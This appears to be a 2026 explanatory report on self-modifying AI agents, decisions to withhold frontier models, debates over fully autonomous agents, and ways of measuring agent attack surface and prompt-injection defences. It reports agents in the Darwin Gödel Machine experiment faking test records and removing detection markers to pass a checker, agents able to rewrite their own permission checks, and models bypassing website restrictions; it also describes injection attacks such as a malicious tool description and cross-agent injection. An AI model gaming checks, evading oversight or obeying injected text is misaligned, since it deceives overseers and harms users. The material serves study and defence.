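Pi can stay small because it is designed so that users who want something it can't do ask the agent to extend itself. Armin Ronacher, a programmer who later became Zechner's colleague at Earendil, writes in *Pi* (2026) that the agent's lack of MCP support at that time was deliberate. He hardly needed to write any extensions by hand.

Pi comes with documentation and examples of extensions, which are small programs that it loads into itself. The user describes a new function, the agent reads the documentation and writes the extension, and Pi reloads it without ending the session. The agent can then test the result and revise it. Ronacher's agent built its own to-do list, a code-review command and a tool for controlling a browser this way. OpenClaw works the same way and is connected to a chat app, so its user can ask for a new ability by sending a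 message.

"Self-modification" covers several changes that differ a lot in their effects.

| What the agent changes | Example | What can go wrong | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its instructions or memory | It saves a note about how the user likes reports | A false or harmful note affects later sessions | Delete the note, if someone finds it |
| Its tools | It writes a script that searches a company's records | The script has a security flaw or does more than the user wanted | Delete the script |
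| Its harness | It rewrites the rules for which commands need approval | It weakens a check on its own behaviour | Restore an earlier version |
| Its model | It trains on its own successful attempts | Its behaviour changes in every task, in ways that are hard to inspect | Return to the earlier model |

In Pi, a single extension can both add a tool and change the harness. It can react to events, replace the way Pi shortens long conversations, or intercept the agent's commands. Ronacher uses one that catches calls to a standard Python installer and redirects them to another program. Users who want permission checks can install an extension that provides them, but the agent can normally edit that extension, because it can edit any file its user can.

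A safeguard that the agent can rewrite is especially weak against a model that keeps looking for ways around obstacles, as the OpenAI model in July 2026 did. An agent inside a well-built container could rewrite its entire harness without being able to change the container. Developers who want a self-extending agent can therefore put its limits where it can't change them.

### What happened when agents improved themselves

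The best-known experiment in which an agent rewrites its own harness is the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues. They started with a simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files, and kept the underlying language model the same throughout. In each round, the system picked an agent from a growing collection, looked at tasks it had failed, and had it change its own code to do better. The system tested the new agent on coding tasks and added it to the collection if it still worked. It kept weaker agents too, because a change that doesn't help at first can lead to one that does.

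After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real programming problems from SWE-bench, up from 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and a step that generated several solutions and picked the best. These changes also helped when the researchers switched to other language models.

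Some agents in the experiment also claimed to have run tests that they had not run, and wrote fake records showing that the tests had passed. The researchers had the system try to fix this, scoring each agent with a program that looked for special markers in its records. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, although the instructions told it not to. It still made things up, but the program could no longer detect this. The researchers caught the problem because they had kept a record of every change and ran the agents in a sandbox under supervision.

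Agents may gain less from rewriting their own harness now. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* mostly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and much of the improvement came from better tools. A year and a half later, Pi and Terminus 2 did well with stronger models and hardly any special tools. The benchmarks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a good model needs less help from its harness.

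The agents in that experiment were trying to improve, but an agent can also become less safe as a side effect of learning from ordinary work. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They compared agents' behaviour before and after the agents changed their own models, memories, tools or workflows. One coding agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code at first, but only 54.4% after it had built up a memory of past tasks, even though nobody had retrained the model or planted anything in the memory.

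In another example from the paper, a customer-service agent learns from its records that refunds lead to high ratings, and starts offering refunds that customers haven't asked for. Each record may be accurate, but the agent draws a harmful lesson from them. Filters that look for planted instructions wouldn't catch this, so misevolution needs a different defence from memory poisoning.

Shao and colleagues also found that agents introduced security flaws when they created and reused their own tools. They saw such problems even in agents built on leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The refusal figures show that a new agent's safety test results may no longer hold after months of use. They don't measure how often a deployed agent would do harm, because they come from a test set of harmful requests.

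Attackers can also exploit an agent's ability to change itself, as *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) showed for OpenClaw's memory. If an agent also writes its own extensions, a hidden instruction could lead it to save malicious code that runs in every later session, even if the instruction never appears in the model's context again.

### Should self-modification need human approval?

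In March 2024, Chinese and Western AI scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, signed a statement in Beijing at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The statement proposed several red lines for AI development, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This rule also covers AI systems that create new systems of similar or greater ability.

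The findings of 2025 support the reasoning behind such a rule. When developers decide that an agent is safe enough, their decision applies to the version they tested. An agent that can change itself can drift away from that version, as the coding agent with the growing memory did. It can also damage the tools for detecting the change, as the agent that removed the markers did. Changes may build on each other faster than people can review them. The scientists in Beijing were mainly worried about AI systems escaping human control, so retraining and creating new models are the central cases.

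Read literally, the rule covers much more. Pi can start another copy of itself from the shell, and a saved note about the user's preferences is a small improvement. A user who asks Pi for a new extension has given a kind of explicit approval, but usually only to the idea, without reading the code. Similarly, researchers approved and supervised the *Darwin Gödel Machine* experiment but did not approve each change in advance. A workable rule has to specify whether people must approve the whole process, each change, or only changes above a certain size.

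Defenders of self-extending agents oppose a broad ban, arguing that agents are useful because they adapt to programs, file formats and habits that no developer can fully foresee. Ronacher's agent fits its user closely because it built its own tools, and Ronacher deletes the ones that are no longer needed. A short script written for one job can also be safer than a large package from a stranger, because it needs fewer privileges and can be easier to check, but only if somebody checks it.

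These benefits come almost entirely from changes to memory and tools. Nothing in Ronacher's account requires the agent to retrain its own model, and a user who wants a custom tool doesn't need the agent to rewrite its own permission checks. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* shows a benefit from changes to the harness, but developers can get that benefit by running the experiments in isolation and reviewing the winning agent before anyone uses it. Requiring human approval for retraining inconveniences ordinary users very little.

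Approval is also more practical for large, infrequent changes, because people pay little attention when an agent asks them something every few minutes. Zechner rejects routine prompts in Pi, but he relies on human approval to protect Pi's own code. After OpenClaw agents began flooding the project with poor contributions, he set up the project to automatically close every newcomer's first proposed change and ask for a short explanation in the contributor's own words. Only contributors he approves can submit code. He says this works to some extent, partly because the agents generally don't come back to read the request. He also advises people to read every line of critical code themselves.

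The same division could apply to an agent's changes to itself. A person can reasonably review a new version of a harness or a newly trained model, with test results from before and after the change. New tools are an intermediate case. A company might let an agent write scripts freely inside a container, but require a review before a script runs outside the container or gets access to customer records.

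Memory is the hardest case for the approval rule. An agent may save dozens of notes a day, and each one can look harmless, as the records of refunds did. If users had to confirm every note, they would probably click through carelessly, as they do with other prompts. Developers could instead repeat the original safety tests at intervals with the agent's current memory loaded, and restore an earlier copy of the memory if the results get worse. Such a test would have revealed the fall in the coding agent's refusals from 99.4% to 54.4% without anyone working out which note had caused it.

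## When are whole models held back, and should fully autonomous agents be built at all?

A developer that doesn't trust a new model can hold back the whole model instead of limiting the agents that run on it. It can keep the model off the market, give it only to selected users, or delay training it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did at least one of these in 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI cited their models' growing skill at hacking. All three presented their restrictions as temporary. Some researchers want a lasting limit and argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents.

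### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but published only a small version. The company feared people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others. It published larger versions in stages and released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduate students had published their own full-size copy in August, so OpenAI could not have kept the capability from the public much longer.

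When Anthropic withheld a model in April 2026, Reddit commenters brought up GPT-2 and asked whether the announcement was hype or marketing (InfoQ, 2026). But Anthropic had watched its model break into software, while OpenAI was guessing in 2019 about what people might do with GPT-2's fluent text.

### What companies held back in 2026

| What the company held back | Who could still use it | What would end the restriction |
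|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Anthropic's staff and a small group of partners working on cyber defence | Safeguards that reliably prevent misuse |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run (August) | Nobody, since the run had not gone ahead | More evidence of alignment, and tests of the safeguards in smaller runs |
| Gemini 4 Argon (September) | A limited group | No fixed date; Google withheld it "for now" |
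| General release of new Claude frontier models (announced in November) | Anthropic's staff, with limits on at least one model | Better classifiers for detecting misuse |
| Pretraining of the next Claude model (November to January) | Nobody, since the model did not exist yet | Enough progress on security and alignment |

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Delaying pretraining postpones the model, so there is nothing for thieves to steal or staff to misuse. Withholding a finished model from the public protects against outsiders but not against accidents inside the company.

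Anthropic chose to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general release, although its safety policy did not require this and the company judged the overall risk of a catastrophe to be low. According to the model's system card, Anthropic's report on its abilities and risks, early signs in training suggested a large jump in ability. For the first time, the company spent 24 hours checking how an early version behaved before letting staff use it widely, from 24 February. The model then proved able to find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave it only to partners who would use it to find and fix such flaws, including Amazon Web Services, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

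The restriction lasted about two months. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its partners. Both use the same underlying model, but in Fable 5 classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (using one model's answers to train another) and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Partners in cyber defence got the model without the cybersecurity classifiers. In September, the next version, Mythos 5.1, was still available only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

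Anthropic had therefore gone from withholding Mythos-class models from the public to releasing one with safeguards. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round the safeguards on almost any request, and found none, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely and hopes to make them slow and expensive enough to catch in time. That may be reasonable, but it protects the public less than the arrangement in May, when only a group of partners could use a Mythos-class model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that, in recent testing, Mythos had needed 31 minutes to write working attack code for a known flaw in the core of Windows.

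Safety may not have been the only reason for the timing. Fable 5 costs less than half as much to use as Mythos Preview did, so the earlier model might have been hard to sell widely anyway. Fortune (2026) notes that the public release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares on the stock market.

Restricting who could use Mythos 5 did not prevent it from harming others. None of the people affected by its malicious upload to PyPI had access to the model.

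A developer can restrict a model to certain people only if it can tell who they are. Three days after the June release, the US government applied export controls that barred Anthropic from offering either new model to foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone until 1 July.

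OpenAI's August hold followed from a written policy. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. For cybersecurity, a model reaches the highest one, Critical, if it can do either of two things without human help:

- find zero-day flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them;
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

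On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

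Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller runs continued so that researchers could study how the model behaved and test the safeguards. OpenAI didn't give a date or test score that would end the hold. It described stricter monitoring for the runs it allowed, and this monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

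*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to its models' attack on Hugging Face, though the attack had made them more urgent. Astra models did reach the public, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) announced one about three months after the hold began.

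Google has also limited the release of its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 September that the company was withholding it from the public for now.

### Anthropic's November delays

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced three separate measures. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough for them. It had also limited how its own staff could use one new model while it strengthened its monitoring. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes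 Amodei as saying the training delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

Customers kept the models they already had while Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier model. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to safety projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

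A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't easily check this, but the independent evaluators who now work inside Anthropic with "employee-like access" could check it more easily.

The announcement also didn't obviously hurt the company with investors. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic had joined the stock market on 19 November, raising $81 billion. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its shares rose on news of the pause. This means that Anthropic's restraint was less costly to its share price than one might expect, though it doesn't show that the delay was a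 publicity move.

### What a delay of two to three days means

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Only about 5–7% of the six-week delay carries through to the date when dangerous capabilities arrive, mainly because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can still run smaller experiments, improve their methods and use existing models to help. When pretraining begins in January, the new model can benefit from what they learned, which makes up for much of the lost time.

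Amodei has proposed a different measure, in which companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland, from the same group, estimates that 14-day waits, repeated for each new model while AI research accelerates, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. That is several times the effect of the six-week training delay, because the wait recurs and directly limits how much new models can help researchers.

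Even so, waiting before using new models has a limited effect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and found that 14-day waits delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and 60-day waits by 126 days. The delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

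All these numbers are forecasts from a model of how quickly AI will speed up its own development, built by a group that expects this to happen very soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows it down. Anyone who doubts that forecast also has reason to doubt the estimate of two to three days.

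The estimate also measures only when dangerous capabilities arrive, not how safe they will be. Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment. If six weeks of work prevents a foreign government from stealing the model, the delay was worthwhile even if the model arrives on the same day it otherwise would have. The estimate excludes the pause on general release and any influence on other companies.

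Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls six weeks a very substantial delay, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, since six weeks can be a large sacrifice for one company in a close race and still make little difference to when the technology arrives. But Amodei considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable, while Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and governments to negotiate an international slowdown.

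### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

Holding back a model denies people its useful abilities along with its dangerous ones. Developers can be more selective by removing documents about a dangerous subject from the training data, so that the model never learns it. This could be especially useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A developer can train such a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can retrain their own copies to comply. If the model never learned the subject, users would have to find the missing knowledge and teach it to the model themselves.

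O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained a series of models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the same kind of data, but with different filters for text about biological threats. Some filters used a list of technical terms to flag suspicious documents, then a small classifier to select which to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

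The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about dangerous biology and about as well on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to add the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. They report that this was more than ten times the resistance of existing safeguards added after pretraining. An attacker would therefore need a large collection of relevant documents as well as a computer, though a well-funded group could gather 300 million tokens.

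The protection was much weaker when the prompt contained the missing information. A filtered model could still read a passage about a dangerous technique and use it to answer questions. This is a serious limitation for agents, because search tools find documents and put them in the model's context. If a developer filters papers on making a virus more infectious out of the training data, but then gives the agent access to the live web, the agent can look up those papers. Filtering works best alongside other omissions, such as restricting the agent to a filtered collection of pages.

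A larger model may also work out some of what it was never taught. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to predict how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The candidate changes were unpublished, and Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for the task, yet Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models. The results were not in the training data, so no filter could have removed them. A filter broad enough to prevent the underlying reasoning might have to remove a lot of ordinary biology. Filtering out hacking ability is similarly difficult, since a model needs to understand how programs work to write them.

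Filtering the data is also hard to undo for users with a good reason to want the knowledge. Fable 5 passes most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, which hinders legitimate research. Because the barrier is a separate classifier, Anthropic can lift it for selected biologists without training another model. A developer that had filtered the data instead would need to train a second, unfiltered model for them.

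### Who wants to stop what?

Filtering and delayed releases are based on the assumption that developers will sell capable agents once they have dealt with the dangers. Several critics question whether developers should build or sell the most autonomous agents at all, though their proposals differ more than the titles of their papers suggest.

| Proposal | What it would stop | What it would allow |
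|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Developing agents that write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance | Agents over which people keep some control |
| Bengio and colleagues | Nothing by law; they want developers to turn away from building ever more capable general-purpose agents | AI that explains and predicts but has no goals, including as a check on agents |
| Marcus | Selling today's open-ended agents with internet access, until someone fixes them | Offline agents, and research inside companies |

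In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that the risk to people grows as they give agents more control. They collected descriptions of agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and sorted the claimed benefits and risks under 14 values. They concluded that more autonomy means more risk for privacy, security, safety and flexibility. They did not measure how often agents at different levels of autonomy caused harm.

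Their security argument is the most specific. If developers write all the code an agent can use, they can build in protections, for example by blocking communication with outsiders. But an agent that can write and run new code can open security holes the developers never thought of. The same problem makes a command shell hard to restrict.

Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Officers discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. The example supports human control only where people have independent information to check, as the officers did. Someone approving an agent's command often sees little beyond the command itself.

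The scope of the proposal is not entirely clear, because the paper defines full autonomy in two ways. In one place, it is writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". A ban based on that definition would still permit an agent that writes any code inside a secure container. In the paper's table of levels, an agent is fully autonomous if it creates and runs new code at all. That definition would include Pi, Claude Code and Codex, and a ban based on it would remove most coding agents from the market.

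Yoshua Bengio, who also signed the Beijing statement on self-improvement, wants developers to build a different kind of AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world without trying to change it. One part would produce theories to explain the data and judge how likely each one is. Another would use those theories to answer questions and estimate its own uncertainty. A chemist could ask how likely a compound is to be toxic, and the system would give a probability. It would have no reason to order the compound, deceive the chemist or resist being switched off, because it would not pursue a goal.

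Scientist AI could also make agents safer. It would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and other software would block the action if the chance was too high. So the proposal allows agents, provided that something more trustworthy checks them. However, the paper is a research plan, and it doesn't show that a system without goals can be as capable as the best agents, or that large-scale training would reliably keep it free of goals.

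*We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026) makes the most immediate demand, which is for the US government to impose a temporary recall. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, wrote it in response to the October news that Claude models had got round restrictions on real websites. He compares agents to cars with defective brakes. He also quotes David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, who says the industry's internal controls fall far short of what people expect of a nuclear power station.

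A recall would not have prevented the incidents Marcus is reacting to, because they happened in Anthropic's evaluations and internal use, and the attack on Hugging Face came from a test at OpenAI. Companies could withdraw every agent from sale and still run the same tests. Marcus also doesn't say what would count as fixing an agent. A car maker can replace a faulty brake and show that the new one works, but no agreed test shows that an agent is safe to have on the internet.

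### Would tools turn into agents anyway?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argues that AI is hard to limit to giving advice because agents perform better.

The first is that people are slow and expensive. If an AI system recommends trades and a person has to approve each one, it will lose to a system that trades by itself. As the system's recommendations improve, the person contributes less but still costs just as much.

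The second is that acting helps a system think. An agent can choose which documents to read, which experiments to run and how long to spend on each part of a problem, and choosing well leads to better answers. A developer who only wants good advice therefore still has a reason to build an agent.

Later developments support much of this argument. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, given protein design tools and no human assistance, matched or beat skilled human operators. It chose where a protein should bind, picked and ran the tools, and recovered from failures. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 finished a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Mythos 5 also worked largely by itself for over a week on data from 138 animal species, and trained a model that outperformed one recently published in *Science* despite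 being 100 times smaller. These examples come from Anthropic and its customers, who presumably picked good ones, but they are still good evidence that autonomy adds some value.

Scientist AI faces a practical version of Branwen's objection. Somebody could ask it which command is most likely to achieve a goal, run the command, report the result and ask again. A short program could repeat these steps indefinitely, and together with the model it would be an agent. Bengio and colleagues can keep goals out of the model, but stopping people from building such a program around it would take restrictions on who can use it and how.

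But Branwen's argument is about performance, not safety. It explains why a limit on autonomy will reduce performance and why people will try to get round it, but it doesn't show that the limit is a mistake. Pollution rules can likewise be justified even though factories could produce more cheaply without them.

### Which arguments does the evidence support?

Evidence from 2026 supports the claim that more autonomous agents can do more harm. The models that broke into real systems planned and carried out long series of actions. But risk also depends on what an agent can access, so an agent with modest autonomy and broad access can be more dangerous than a very autonomous one in a sealed container. Muse, for example, could give out Matt Robb's address without writing any code.

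Mitchell and colleagues wrote that they could find no clear benefit of fully autonomous agents. That claim is now hard to defend if any agent that writes and runs code counts as fully autonomous, because people pay for coding agents that do this routinely. It is easier to defend under their narrower definition, because none of the successes Anthropic describes required the model to bypass a limit someone had set. When models did bypass such limits, the reported results were stolen data, deleted records and delayed research.

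This favours graded autonomy, in which developers let agents do more as evidence of their reliability grows, while keeping some limits fixed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend something close to this, since they prefer semi-autonomous systems to none. Graded autonomy would preserve most of the benefits that Branwen predicted, because an agent can choose its own experiments inside a container that stops it from sending email.

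Graded autonomy depends on the fixed limits holding and on developers judging correctly when an agent is ready for more autonomy. Companies have not yet ensured either. Several sandboxes failed in 2026, and Anthropic admitted in the system card for Mythos Preview that it found oversights late in testing that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities. It added that it relies increasingly on subjective impressions to judge what a model can do, because Mythos Preview gets nearly perfect scores on many of the tests that are easy to interpret.

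Marcus is right that current agents are too unreliable to be trusted with unrestricted access. Even the newer Claude models sometimes behaved badly in Anthropic's recreated hacking test. But that test was designed to tempt the model, so it doesn't measure the risk to someone who asks an agent to compare hotel prices. A general recall would remove many low-risk uses along with the dangerous ones. A narrower recall, covering agents that combine internet access with strong hacking skills and no working classifiers, would fit the evidence better. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos 5 are already similar, although its vetted partners are exempt.

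The critics and a leading developer largely agree about one kind of full autonomy. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei believes it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to have AI models build their own successors, which build theirs in turn, without any human intervention or understanding. A ban on this would take almost nothing away from ordinary users today, since Amodei says that AI can't yet do it. But it would be hard to define what the ban covers, because AI already writes much of the code that companies use to develop new models.

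## How can one tell when a capability costs more than it is worth?

A developer deciding whether to give an agent web access or a payment tool has to compare how much more useful the agent would become with how much more harm it could do. Both are hard to measure. Security researchers have counted the ways an attacker can get into ordinary programs for decades, and since 2024 they have also measured how many tasks an agent completes and how many attacks on it succeed. The results are useful for comparing designs, but they can't give a capability a single risk rating that applies to every agent, because the same capability may be harmless in one agent and disastrous in another.

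### Measuring attack surface

In an early approach, Howard, Pincus and Wing's *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* judged whether one version of a system was more secure than another by counting "attack opportunities", such as open network connections, instead of known bugs. A count of known bugs leaves out the ones nobody has found yet, but an open connection can be counted even if nobody has found a bug in the code behind it.

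Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *An Attack Surface Metric*, turned this into a formula. They list the methods an outsider can call (the program's functions), the channels an outsider can connect through, and the data items an outsider can read or write. Each one gets a score for the damage an attacker could do with it, divided by a score for the effort of reaching it. Adding up the ratios gives three totals:

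attack surface = (sum over methods, sum over channels, sum over data items) of damage potential ÷ effort

A function that runs with full administrator rights might score 5 for damage, which is divided by the effort needed to reach it. If anyone on the internet can call the function, the effort is 1 and it adds 5 to the attack surface total. If only a logged-in administrator can call it, the effort might be 5, and it adds 1. A developer can therefore shrink the attack surface by removing the function, reducing its rights or making it harder to reach. People choose the scores, so the totals are better for comparing two versions of a program than for judging one program by itself.

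The effort score becomes unreliable when a system follows natural language. Anyone who can get an agent to read a sentence can try to make it send an email, even if the email tool is rated as hardly reachable by outsiders because it accepts calls only from the agent. How hard that is depends on the model, the wording of the attack and the task in progress, so it can change when the company switches models, even if the tool stays the same. Adding up separate scores also hides combinations, because access to private files and the ability to post online add the same amount to the total whether or not one agent has both.

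*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) adapts the measure to agents by counting the risky tools visible to the model at each step. A tool scores 0 if it only reads, 1 if it makes reversible changes such as saving a draft, and 4 if it takes actions such as sending, deleting or paying. An email agent that can read, draft, send and delete has a weighted attack surface of 0 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, even if the user only wants a summary.

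Iyer and Babu's system hides each risky tool until the task needs it and a trusted source, such as the user, has authorised it. They tested the system with seven models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B. It stopped injected calls to the hidden tools, and the agents still completed tasks that legitimately needed those tools. The protection failed when injected text could fake the authorisation. Iyer and Babu also acknowledge that scoring each tool separately misses tools that are dangerous only in combination.

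### Testing usefulness and security together

An agent that does nothing is perfectly secure, so a security score means little without a score for usefulness. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test that reports both. The test simulates an office suite, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It combines 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel, with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. In each case, something the agent reads while it works contains the attacker's instructions.

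AgentDojo measures how many tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes correctly under attack, and how often the attacker achieves their goal. Ordinary software checks the simulated accounts afterwards to see, for example, whether the money went to the right person. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

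One of the most effective defences tested was to remove, for the length of each task, the tools that the task doesn't need. The model chooses which tools to keep before the agent reads any outside text. If the user wants a summary of their email, for example, the agent can read mail but not send it. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, this defence lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%.

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated the GPT-4o results on 76 of the tasks. With the tool filter, 6.5% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 69.7% of tasks when nobody was attacking, about the same as the 67.1% it completed with no defence. With a classifier that looked for injections, 7.9% of attacks succeeded, but completion fell to 42.1% because the classifier raised too many false alarms and each one stopped the agent.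 These results show that removing tools an agent doesn't need can leave task completion almost unchanged. They don't show that removing tools always reduces completion less than guardrails do, since newer classifiers may do much better.

The filter can't help when the task and the attack need the same tool, which was true of 17% of the security cases. An agent paying a bill needs a payment tool, which an attacker can try to use to pay someone else. The filter also fails when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need. In a long session with several tasks, an attacker could inject an instruction to wait until a later task makes the right tool available.

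An attacker can also target the step that chooses an agent's tools. In a small pilot with a Qwen model, *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) found that no attacks succeeded in 108 runs when the agent saw about 2.4 tools, while 14.8% succeeded in the ordinary setup. But when the catalogue contained a malicious tool whose description included an instruction to always select it, the language model that picked the tools selected it in all 39 tasks. A developer who relies on automatic selection therefore needs to control what goes into the catalogue.

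### The price of CaMeL's guarantees

CaMeL, a system by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, can also restrict how an agent uses a tool it needs. It combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns, so one model writes a program for the task before another reads any outside text. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the data against security rules before every tool call. For example, a rule might stop the agent from emailing a private file's contents to anyone who isn't allowed to read the file. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with "comparable task performance".

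In a later paper, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found a larger loss in performance on 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four specialised agents. CaMeL lowered the completion rate for all five models tested, by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points.

Most of the failures happened because the program was fixed before anyone had seen the data. For example, a helper agent that can't find a machine's readings for the requested dates may return readings for nearby dates. An ordinary agent could notice this and try again, but CaMeL's program may carry on with the wrong readings.

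Peters-Gill and colleagues measured security separately, running 949 attacks per model on a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents. They turned on CaMeL's separation of instructions from data but left its optional security rules off.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
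| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL is clearly valuable for GPT-4.1, but in these results it makes GPT-5.5 less useful and no more secure. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's attack success rate of zero doesn't mean it is immune, because stronger attacks that adapt to the model might succeed. CaMeL's guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, a benefit that a benchmark can't measure. Flash Lite completed only 27.8% of the ordinary tasks, so its low attack success rate probably reflects weakness more than caution.

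The guarantee also has limits. All the attacks that still succeeded had crossed from one agent to another. The first agent correctly treated a web page as data, but then put the page's text into its instructions for a second agent, which obeyed that text. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a version that also keeps data and instructions separate between agents. No attack succeeded against it, but its average score on the professional tasks was another 3.2 points lower.

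### Measuring unnecessary power

An attack success rate depends on which attacks the testers tried. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how many unnecessary actions a defence would allow if the agent attempted them. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks a banking agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent, which requires changing one scheduled payment. The notice also contains an injected instruction to redirect a different scheduled payment to the attacker, using the same tool. A defence that checks only the tool's name has to allow both changes or block both.

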